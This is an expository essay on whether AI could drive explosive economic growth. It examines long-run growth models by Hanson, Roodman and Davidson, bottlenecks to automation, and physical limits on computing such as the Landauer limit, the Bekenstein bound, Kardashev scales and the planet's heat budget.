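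That contest began after the easy gains had been taken, which made it a hard test but perhaps a fair one. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with a harvest but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, handing research to AI could produce a burst of improvement that soon fades. Cunningham and colleagues show that a burst can also end because AI helps with only part of the job. Suppose the cost of training is the sum of the costs of two processes. If AI makes one almost free but cannot improve the other, the total never falls below the cost of the second, and progress stalls until AI can help with that one too.

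Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with each gain in AI capability, the number that would help most with estimating the feedback loop. They suggest a randomized trial to measure how much more productive researchers become when they move to a more capable model. They also ask AI companies to publish the share of their research budgets spent on running AI agents, for which they could find no public data.

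## What twelve thousand years of economic growth can tell us

Measurements of the AI research loop go back only a few years. Economists who want a longer record have turned to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, and asked how often its growth has sped up. Growth has sped up enormously over the past twelve thousand years, though not in the last sixty. Two models of this record lead to growth far faster than any in living memory. They differ on how that growth would arrive and on what the recent steadiness means.

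### How anyone knows the output of 10,000 BCE

Nobody measured output in 10,000 BCE, so researchers multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts with 4 million people living on \$400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, which makes \$1.6 billion. The \$400 is a figure for bare subsistence from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who also estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and many later dates. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumes that income per person rose whenever population did. His series implies these growth rates:

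| Period | GWP at the end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 78 | 0.07% |
| 1–1000 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 741 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1960 | 8,407 | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 13,751 | 5.0% |
| 1970–2019 | 73,640 | 3.5% |

The early output figures mostly reflect population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, population in the series rises 42-fold and income per person rises 17%, so any acceleration in ancient output is little more than an acceleration in population. The gap-filling rule also gets the direction of change wrong in at least one episode. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but world income per person in the series falls slightly between 1300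 and 1400.

The population figures are weak too. Roodman uses a database built for climate modelling as a guide to the uncertainty, which it puts at 100% in either direction for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. He therefore gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. Published population histories rarely differ by more than 30%, but this offers little reassurance because their authors have copied and adjusted each other's numbers for decades.

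None of this changes the basic finding. If output in 10,000 BCE was really twice the estimate, average growth over the next ten thousand years drops from 0.04% a year to 0.03%, and either figure is about a hundredth of today's rate. But errors of this size can easily hide whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, and forecasts based on the record depend on which it was.

### History as a sequence of growth modes

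The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, bets on jumps. In his model the world economy has passed through a few eras, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. A revision from May 2000 fits the model to 54 estimates of world product reaching back to two million BCE. His preferred version has three economic modes:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
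|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

For comparison he adds the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared.

To join one mode to the next, Hanson uses a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. If $x$ is the output of the old mode and $y$ that of the new one, the total is

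$$C(x,y,a) = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

At $a = 1$, the two modes add up. With a larger $a$, the total follows whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old one. An $a$ just above zero spreads the change over a long period. The best-fitting $a$ is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better tools.

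He suggests that the simplest explanation for why people didn't use the faster mode earlier is that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or technical level. If so, there may be further modes that today's economy is too small to support.

In each new growth mode, the economy doubled about 150 to 240 times as fast as in the one before. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. Counting how far output grew during each earlier mode puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both long past. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. In the May 2000 text, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the December abstract of Hanson (2000), he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

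"Weakly" seems about right, because the estimate of a few weeks rests on three jumps. One of them compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of human numbers, which Hanson concedes are not directly comparable. The hunting mode itself depends on two prehistoric population figures. One figure, half a million people about 750,000 BCE, comes from a 1984 paper, but Roodman noticed that the paper's own inputs multiply to 9.65 million. The author readily assumed there was a mistake when Roodman wrote to him. Taken literally, the corrected figure would mean that the human population shrank before farming began.

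The forecast also depends on the form of the equation. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the preferred version. With the plain sum, the same reasoning about jumps gives a next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. In a test using only data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

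Growth since 2000 offers another test of the model. The model predicts that industry overtakes farming in 2020, when growth should be the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year, and should still be climbing towards 11%. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson repeated that the economy was still slowly approaching a six-year doubling time. But growth averaged 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, a rate at which output doubles in about twenty years. The current mode has not grown as the model predicted, which is a reason to put less trust in the model's account of the next one.

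### Growth that feeds on itself, with accidents

Roodman replaces the separate modes with a single process. His paper dates from June 2020 but did not appear on the arXiv preprint server until May 2026. Its data end in 2019.

He begins with a standard production equation in which output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, capital $K$, population $P$, education and skills $H$, and natural resources $R$. With his illustrative exponents it reads

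$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}P^{0.3}H^{0.3}R^{0.1}$$

If natural resources are fixed, doubling capital, people and skills multiplies output by 1.87. Doubling technology as well multiplies output by 3.7, because any number of people can use the same idea at once, while only one person can use a given plough. Society then reinvests part of its output in each input, feeding more children, building more tools and supporting more invention, so the next round starts from a larger base.

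Roodman shows that growth in such a system almost always accelerates or decays rather than holding steady. In one pair of simulations, the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differ by about 0.3%. One economy stagnates for a long time and then grows explosively around 1800, while the other never leaves poverty. Textbook models avoid this instability by assuming that some input, usually technology or labour, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model.

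To compare the idea with history he boils it down to one variable:

$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{B} - d + \text{random shocks}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of reinvestment, $d$ is the rate at which productive capacity wears out, and $B$ measures how much faster a larger economy grows. Apart from wear and shocks, this is the earlier growth equation with $r = 1 + B$, so any $B$ above zero leads to a finite-time singularity. He estimates $B$ at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), which means the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

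Adding randomness takes care because an epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. A shock in 3000 BCE can therefore shift the timing of everything afterwards by centuries. Roodman handles this by tracking $X = Y^{-B}$ instead of output $Y$. Without shocks or depreciation, $X$ falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when output becomes infinite. With shocks, $X$ follows a random process that financial economists had already worked out, so he can calculate the probability of each possible path.

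His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), shows twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527 CE. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but avoidable. But when the simulations start from output in 2019, the chance of never exploding is about 1 in $10^{69}$, and the median explosion date is 2047, give or take 16 years. The random shocks shrink along with $X$, so by now they can do very little to reverse its decline.

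That tiny probability assumes the equation is right, and the model's record gives reason to doubt it. The simulated histories appear to fit the data very well, with most observations between their 40th and 60th percentiles, but the model's predictions are less accurate. When Roodman fits the model only to data before each date and uses it to predict the next figure, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all land above the 90th percentile, and the figures since 1990 come out low. A good random model's errors should follow no pattern, but this model underestimates the whole industrial take-off and then overestimates recent growth.

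The choice of data also affects the results. The preferred version uses one figure per decade after 1950, and switching to annual figures moves the median explosion from 2047 to 2073. When the record starts a million years ago, one version of the fit gives early humans a 98% chance of never taking off. Uncertainty in the ancient figures matters less. When Roodman scales all of them down or up by their margin of error, the median date moves only to 2050 or 2043. But this test shifts every early figure in the same direction, so it cannot show whether growth came in steps.

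He thinks the world economy is less stable than two calm centuries make it seem and could surge or collapse, but he does not expect output to become infinite. In one simulation of the larger model, natural resources grow slowly on their own but economic activity depletes them. Their growth brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years, and then the booming economy exhausts them and output drops to zero.

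### One record, two forecasts

When the growth rate is plotted against the size of the economy, Hanson's model forms a staircase, with long flat stretches and a few steep rises, while in Roodman's the points scatter around a slope. Over the staircase's two economic transitions, growth rates rose almost in proportion to output, so the two patterns look much alike over a long enough span. Telling them apart requires good data from the stretches between transitions, where the record consists of interpolated guesses. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise leaves open whether the modern era came from continuous acceleration or from a new mode of growth.

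Hanson's staircase model would also reach infinity at a finite date if ever-faster growth modes kept arriving and each lasted a similar number of doublings, because the eras would shorten so quickly. Hanson does not assume that this happens, and expects physical limits to stop the process within a few decades of the next transition.

Their forecasts for the coming decades are very different. On a slope, a larger economy should already be growing faster. Roodman's fitted equation gives about 7% growth for an economy the size of the world's in 2019, but actual growth was 2.9%. Without shocks or wear, the earlier formula for the date of a singularity reduces to $t^{*} = 1/(Bg)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. With $B = 0.55$ and growth of 7%, that is about 25 years, which is close to his result. With growth of 2.9%, it is about 62 years, or roughly 2080. This correction is crude because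 it keeps the feedback and only lowers the starting growth rate, but it shows how much the 2047 date depends on growth that had not happened.

The predicted date has also moved later. The model put the median explosion in 2031 when it was fitted to the same series cut off in 2000. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a similar extrapolation in which world population became infinite on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

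Slow growth today is much weaker evidence against a staircase. A new mode could begin as a tiny part of the economy and not show up in the totals until shortly before it took over. In one of Hanson's illustrations, a new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years. Because a new mode can stay hidden for so long, the model gives almost no warning and is very hard to refute. Neither curve explains why growth accelerated or why it stopped accelerating, and a forecast needs some explanation of both.

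### The feedback from population, and how it broke

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, new ideas raised output, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop stopped working around 1880. As families in the richer countries became better off, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at roughly 2% a year since about 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

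The research equation from the previous section shows how much depends on that one link. It gives the growth rate of technology as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

In a simple model of a farming society with a fixed amount of land, food output is $A L^{2/3}$ and population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. Population is then proportional to $A^3$, so doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people. With illustrative values of 0.5 for $\lambda$ and 1 for $\beta$, eight times as many people make research 2.8 times as fast. New ideas are also harder to find, which halves that speed, but growth is still about 40% faster than before. Growth can therefore accelerate for thousands of years even as ideas get steadily harder to find.

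If parents instead choose family size for reasons unrelated to output, population $L$ grows at a rate $n$ that doesn't depend on output, and technology growth settles at $\lambda n/\beta$. With the same values and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows 0.5% a year. If population stops growing, technology eventually stops growing too.

This account explains the shape of the record better than either fitted curve does, but it doesn't fit everywhere. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. Davidson answers that what matters is the number of researchers, which kept growing exponentially. It could outpace the population only because a rising share of people went into research, and that share cannot rise forever. He therefore considers stagnation later this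 century highly plausible, since slower population growth should mean slower growth in the number of researchers and fewer new ideas.

Roodman's equation assumes, in effect, that the old loop is still running, so 2047 is a poor guide to when AI might transform the economy. The model could describe what happens once something restores the loop, but it can't predict when that will be.

### Whether AI labour could restore it

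AI is the obvious candidate, because companies can build more of it whenever doing so is profitable. In Davidson's version, new ideas raise output, the extra output funds more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. If AI can replace people very effectively in both research and ordinary production, this loop no longer depends on people having more children. He calls growth "explosive" when gross world product rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

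Much of the effect would appear even without faster research. Today, extra machines are worth less and less as a factory runs out of workers to run them. If machines can do all the work, each one adds as much as the last and output is simply $Y = AK$. An economy that invests a share $i$ of its output and loses a share $d$ of its capital each year then grows at

$$g = iA - d$$

Roodman's illustrative economy invests 25% of its output and loses 3% of its capital to wear each year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows at 5.3%, which is above the present rate, and no shortage of workers slows it down. To reach 30%, each dollar of capital must produce about \$1.32 a year, which means a robot or data centre pays back its cost in roughly nine months. People could also reach 30% with slower payback by consuming less and investing more. These conditions are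 extreme by present standards, but they do not require infinite or even better-than-human intelligence.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar position in their 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth from AI automation. They stress that developers could enlarge an AI workforce quickly, which would bring back increasing returns. After weighing objections that include regulation and production bottlenecks, they find explosive growth plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but they do not think the evidence justifies high confidence.

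In the survey of economists that Davidson discusses, the average forecast for growth in world income per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all of the economists thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. He notes that the survey gave them only twentieth-century data and never mentioned AI or the longer record of growth. Their forecasts are better evidence about growth if the recent past continues than about growth if machines replace workers.

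A deeper objection is that essential tasks which are hard to improve, such as those machines cannot yet do, can hold back growth even when everything else improves very fast. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued this in 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A car factory with limitless free engines but a shortage of tyres still produces few cars. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the goods and services that improve slowly make up more and more of the economy.

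The CES formula that joins Hanson's growth modes can express this too, if the exponent is negative. Let automated tasks account for a share $S$ of the economy at the start, and let AI multiply their output by $x$ while the other tasks stay as they are. Total output, starting from 1, becomes

$$Y = \left(Sx^{a} + 1 - S\right)^{1/a}$$

With $a = -1$, even infinite progress in the automated tasks raises output only to $1/(1-S)$:

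| Share automated | Most that output can rise | Annual growth if this takes 20 years | If it takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 3.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 12% | 33% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 26% | 78% |

The table uses an assumed exponent, and a different one would change the results greatly. There is no ceiling when $a$ is close to zero, and the ceilings are lower when it is below $-1$. Under the assumed exponent, if AI could do 90% of the work and no more, world growth could exceed 30% a year for most of a decade before eventually falling back. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but whether they also prevent a period of explosive growth depends on how large the automated share gets and how quickly.

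It also matters which tasks have not been automated. A bottleneck in human labour disappears if AI and robots eventually learn the remaining tasks, and high prices for those tasks would give companies a strong reason to automate them. Limits on land, energy and the time experiments take are harder to overcome. Some tasks may stay with people because customers demand it or the law requires it. Davidson considers limits to automation a serious objection, but still finds explosive growth by 2100 plausible, though "far from certain".

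The 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues separates narrow capabilities from broad ones, so software could advance very fast while GWP grew at its usual few percent a year. The reverse is also possible, because machines that could do most ordinary jobs but were poor at research would let output grow through capital accumulation alone.

Either kind of change would be slow to show up in growth statistics. Suppose an automated sector makes up 1% of the world economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth in the first year is 4%, a rate the world economy has reached many times without AI. In the fifth year it is 15%, higher than in any year on record.

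## How much computing physics allows

Hanson and Ord both expect physical limits to end very fast growth eventually. Physicists can quantify several of these limits for computing. They apply to the heat a computer gives off, how fast it changes state, how much information it can hold, and how long its parts take to exchange signals.

### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that destroying information costs energy. Some logical operations destroy none. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND does destroy information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. So does resetting a memory cell to 0. But the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. As the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*,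 the information in an erased bit therefore has to go somewhere. If no other part of the computer keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The Landauer limit is the least energy this takes:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K) the limit is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough for at most $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Experimenters reported verifying the principle in 2012, and a high-precision test followed in 2014. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites both.

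Only erasing information must release at least this much heat. In the 1950s John von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation must, but in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone. It keeps its intermediate results until it has copied out the answer, then runs backwards to clear them. In principle the heat per operation can then be as small as the designer likes.

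Today's chips are far less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates that current AI hardware performs about $10^{12}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) per joule. If we guess that each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, the limit allows $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per joule, about 350,000 times the current figure. If efficiency doubled every two years, conventional chips would reach the limit in about 37 years.

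Engineers build partly reversible circuits, which recover some of the electric charge that an ordinary chip discards at each switch. But *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing them, reports that speed falls roughly in proportion to the energy saved, so a circuit that saves half the energy runs at about half the speed. These circuits also need extra wiring and extra steps to hold intermediate results and undo them. According to Daniel Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, they still move thousands of times the thermal energy $kT$ at each logic node. He proposes using electron spins at 4 K instead. He calculates that, with losses like those of an existing device, these would dissipate about 100 times the Landauer limit for that temperature, and he thinks a better design could go below that limit.

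The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the computer's temperature, but cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings saves no energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator that moves heat from 4 K to a 300 K room multiplies the energy used by 75, which cancels the saving from the lower temperature. Cold helps only where the surroundings are cold too, as in deep space at 2.7 K. There, heat has to leave as radiation, and the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed for each erasure, but the computer needs eight times the radiator area to keep erasing at the same rate.

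### Speed, memory and distance

Landauer's limit concerns energy that a computer uses up. Energy that it merely contains may limit its speed. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that a quantum system with average energy $E$ above its lowest level needs a minimum time to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. If each logical operation requires one such change, the number of operations per second is at most

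$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Converting all its mass to energy gives $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, and so $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components does not help, since each would run more slowly.

Lloyd's figure relies on the questionable assumption that every operation needs its own distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that carries out any number of operations while passing through only about three such states. At any moment the system is spread over many steps of the calculation. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps stay in order because their timings shift together. Longer calculations therefore reach ever higher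 speeds for the same energy. This means Lloyd's figure is a limit for one broad way of computing, but not for every way. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also needs assumptions about how densely a computer can pack information and how fast signals can travel.

This limit is also far beyond anything an engineer could use. Lloyd estimates that his hypothetical laptop could store $2 \times 10^{31}$ bits, but its contents would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvins, which he likens to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun puts out. His alternative for ordinary matter stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and performs about $10^{40}$ operations per second. This design is more believable, but getting data in and out would be hard. Reading $10^{23}$ bits one after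 another, at a trillion a second, would take about three thousand years.

Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit on storage in 1981. He imagined dropping an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from view, while the hole's own entropy grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and size. Total entropy would fall, against the second law of thermodynamics, unless the object had obeyed a limit to begin with. For a system of energy $E$ that fits inside a sphere of radius $R$, the limit in bits is

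$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere this comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits, nearly a hundred billion times Lloyd's estimate for the same laptop. A black hole reaches the limit exactly. But a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits, and Lloyd reckons it would evaporate in about $10^{-19}$ seconds.

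Physicists have argued about what the bound covers. Don Page proposed a sphere divided into many thin metal shells, each holding its own light wave. Adding shells adds possible states without adding energy to the light, so the entropy eventually exceeds the bound. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, replied that Page had left out the mass of the shells, which adds more than enough energy to keep the whole system within the bound. He wrote that nobody any longer disputed the bound for complete, isolated systems with weak gravity. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) still calls it a conjecture, because it is hard to define where a complete system ends. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, describe its use as a general limit on information as "folklore rather than established fact". In the communication set-up they studied, ordinary bits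 obey the bound, but an exotic kind of quantum message can exceed it if the limits on size and energy apply only to the receiver. These disputes give engineers little reason to expect a storage device that exceeds the bound.

Distance matters much sooner. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's laptop, and in that time each of the laptop's bits could flip about ten billion times, so its parts would have to work almost independently. A computer as wide as Earth's orbit would need nearly 17 minutes to send a signal across. It could run an enormous number of separate jobs, but any thought that needed the whole computer would be slow.

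### The power of a planet and a star

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilizations by the power they command. A Type I civilization uses power on the scale of a planet, Type II the whole output of its star and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the ranks into a continuous index:

$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

where $P$ is power in watts. Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which makes $K$ about 0.73. This sounds as though we are three quarters of the way to Type I, but the index is logarithmic, and reaching 1 would take 500 times as much power.

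Sharma's paper, from May 2026, converts these ranks into computing. If a civilization devotes a share $f$ of its power to computing and gets $\eta$ operations from each joule, it can perform

$$C = fP\eta$$

operations per second. He sets $\eta$ at the $10^{12}$ FLOP per joule already mentioned, and divides the result by $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, his central estimate for a human brain. With all power going to computing, this gives:

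| Civilization | Power (watts) | FLOP per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth today | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 2 billion |
| Type I | $10^{16}$ | $10^{28}$ | 1 trillion |
| Type II | $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{38}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Type III | $4 \times 10^{37}$ | $4 \times 10^{49}$ | $4 \times 10^{33}$ |

Sharma describes the Type I figure as the energy striking a planet, but Earth intercepts about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, some 17 times more. The estimate of the brain's computing power makes a bigger difference. Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ instructions per second would multiply the last column by 100. Sharma allows for an error of up to a hundredfold in either direction and cautions that a brain-equivalent is only a unit of comparison and does not imply that so much silicon amounts to a mind.

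He concludes that physical capacity does not currently limit machine cognition. Citing the International Energy Agency, he puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), an average of 47 gigawatts and 0.24% of the energy the world uses. He roughly estimates that only 5 to 30% of the computing was for AI, or a few hundred thousand to a million brain-equivalents. The agency's main projection is that data centres will use about 945 TWh in 2030, which implies growth of 15% a year.

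Sharma considers three scenarios for 2035. Each starts from a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 and assumes a different growth rate for the largest runs. He also assigns each scenario an efficiency and asks what share of the world's present energy use would supply one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people. The last column of the table is calculated from his figures.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of largest runs | Efficiency in 2035 (FLOP per joule) | Share of world energy for one brain-equivalent each | Energy for one training run |
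|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5-fold | $10^{13}$ | 50% | 670 TWh |
| Better | 4.2-fold | $10^{14}$ | 5% | 340 TWh |
| Optimistic | 10-fold | $10^{15}$ | 0.5% | 83,000 TWh |

The scenarios are internally inconsistent. A single run in the Current scenario would use more electricity than all data centres combined did in 2024, and one in the Optimistic scenario would take about half of the world's yearly energy. When Sharma later checks feasibility, he finds that the three growth rates need efficiencies of roughly $10^{14}$, $10^{15}$ and $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$. The last is at or beyond the Landauer limit for ordinary chips, and he calls that scenario a stress test. The per-person figures, however, are based on the lower efficiencies, so they can be used to estimate what would happen if chips became 10, 100 or 1,000 times as efficient, but are of little use for predicting where present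 growth leads.

The Landauer limit gives a budget for the Sun that doesn't depend on today's chips. Dividing its output by the cost of an erasure at room temperature gives

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}\ \text{W}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{47}\ \text{erasures per second}$$

At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, this would run $10^{28}$ brain-equivalents, or about a billion billion for every person now alive. The machines would also have to shed their heat, and radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 K would take a sphere 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. At 30 K the same power would allow ten times as many erasures, but the sphere would have to be 100 times wider, and light would take two days to cross it.

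### How long growth could continue

If power use grows by a fraction $g$ each year, the time it takes to rise from $P_0$ to $P$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(P/P_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Starting from $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, the results are:

| Limit | Multiple of present use | At 2% a year | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700 | 460 years | 65 years | 35 years |
| The Sun's full output | 19 trillion | 1,500 years | 220 years | 120 years |

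World energy use has grown at about 2% a year since 1964. The 30% column uses Davidson's threshold for explosive growth in output, though energy use may grow more slowly than output.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make a similar calculation but draw a more alarming conclusion. They argue that AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year and so collapse "multi-millennial expansion timelines into decades". They calculate the time to reach a limit as $t = k/r$, where $r$ is the continuous growth rate and $k$ is the natural logarithm of the limit divided by present demand. For the Sun's full output, $k$ is 30.6, so demand growing at 15% would take 204 years to reach it, and only the limits on Earth would arrive within decades. Their table shows 200 years because it rounds $k$ to 30, while the 220 above assumes growth that compounds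 once a year.

Nachtrieb and Smith's case for 15% is thin. The figure is the growth rate of data centres over five years, and data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Applying it to all energy use from today overstates the sector's starting size several hundredfold. Even from their actual size, data centres growing at 15% a year would need the Sun's whole output in about 240 years. The bigger problem is extending a five-year trend for two centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith list forces that could slow it, including more expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from a move into space.

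Their best point still holds. The exact size of the limit hardly matters, because the time it takes to reach it depends on the logarithm of that size. If the Sun were ten times as bright, 15% annual growth could continue for only 15 more years.

An earlier calculation reached a similar date for Earth. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes work by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, who estimated that computing used energy equal to two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth and would need all of that sunlight in about a century. That implies growth of roughly 17% a year. They concluded that a singularity, in which machines become superhuman and transform civilization, would have to happen before the energy ran out. A century is long compared with most AI forecasts, so this constraint is weak unless progress depends on energy use growing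 much faster.

### Heat on Earth and computing in orbit

Heat would limit computing on Earth before the energy supply did. Nearly all the energy a computer draws becomes heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Fossil fuels, fission and fusion add heat, while solar and wind power mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway.

Nachtrieb and Smith set the limit at a surface temperature of 373 K, the boiling point of water, and find that energy from such sources, growing at 15%, would heat the surface to that point in 67 years. Their equation starts from 255 K, the temperature Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual average of about 288 K brings the date forward by about five years. A lower limit would make more sense, because people and crops would be in trouble long before the surface got that hot.

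One degree of warming is a more useful threshold. Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight, and because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, warming the surface by 1 K takes roughly

$$\frac{4 \times 1.2 \times 10^{17}\ \text{W}}{288} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{W}$$

of added heat, before counting any feedbacks in the climate, which would probably lower the figure. This is about 80 times all the energy people now use. Growth of 2% a year would reach it in 220 years and growth of 15% in 32. At today's efficiency, that much power would run about 17 of Sharma's brain-equivalents for each of 10 billion people.

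Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect heat to become AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades", ahead of data and capital. That looks too early for data centres alone. Their heat output would have to grow about 36,000-fold to warm the planet directly by one degree, which would take 75 years at 15% annual growth. Carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them is a separate, more immediate problem.

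Moving computers off the planet would avoid the limit. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator in early 2026 to launch a constellation of AI data centres, citing progress towards a Type II civilization as one reason. LoneStar Data Holdings also plans to put computing in space. Space offers near-constant sunlight and independence from crowded power grids and scarce water.

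Data centres in orbit would need large radiators because a vacuum is a good insulator, as Zhu and Zhu point out, so supporters' claim of free cooling is misleading. A flat panel at 300 K that radiates from both faces sheds about 920 watts per square metre, so one gigawatt of computing needs at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, plus about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. Running all the data centres of 2024 in orbit would take around 50 square kilometres of radiators. Physics permits that, and whether anyone does it depends on the cost of launching and repairing the equipment. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth, so each orbital data centre has to run for some time before it has kept more heat off the planet than its launch released.

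For comparison, the Stargate project run by OpenAI and its partners aims for 10 gigawatts on the ground by 2029. Terafab, a venture of Elon Musk's companies, aspires to produce over a terawatt of AI computing capacity every year, more than 20 times the average power used by all data centres in 2024. Sharma notes that construction of Terafab has not begun.

### Operations and intelligence

A physical system can perform a huge number of operations without being intelligent. Lloyd treats the collision of two heavy atomic nuclei in a particle accelerator as a computation, and finds that it performs about 10,000 operations in $10^{-25}$ seconds. This rate is ten trillion times the one Sharma assumes for a human brain.

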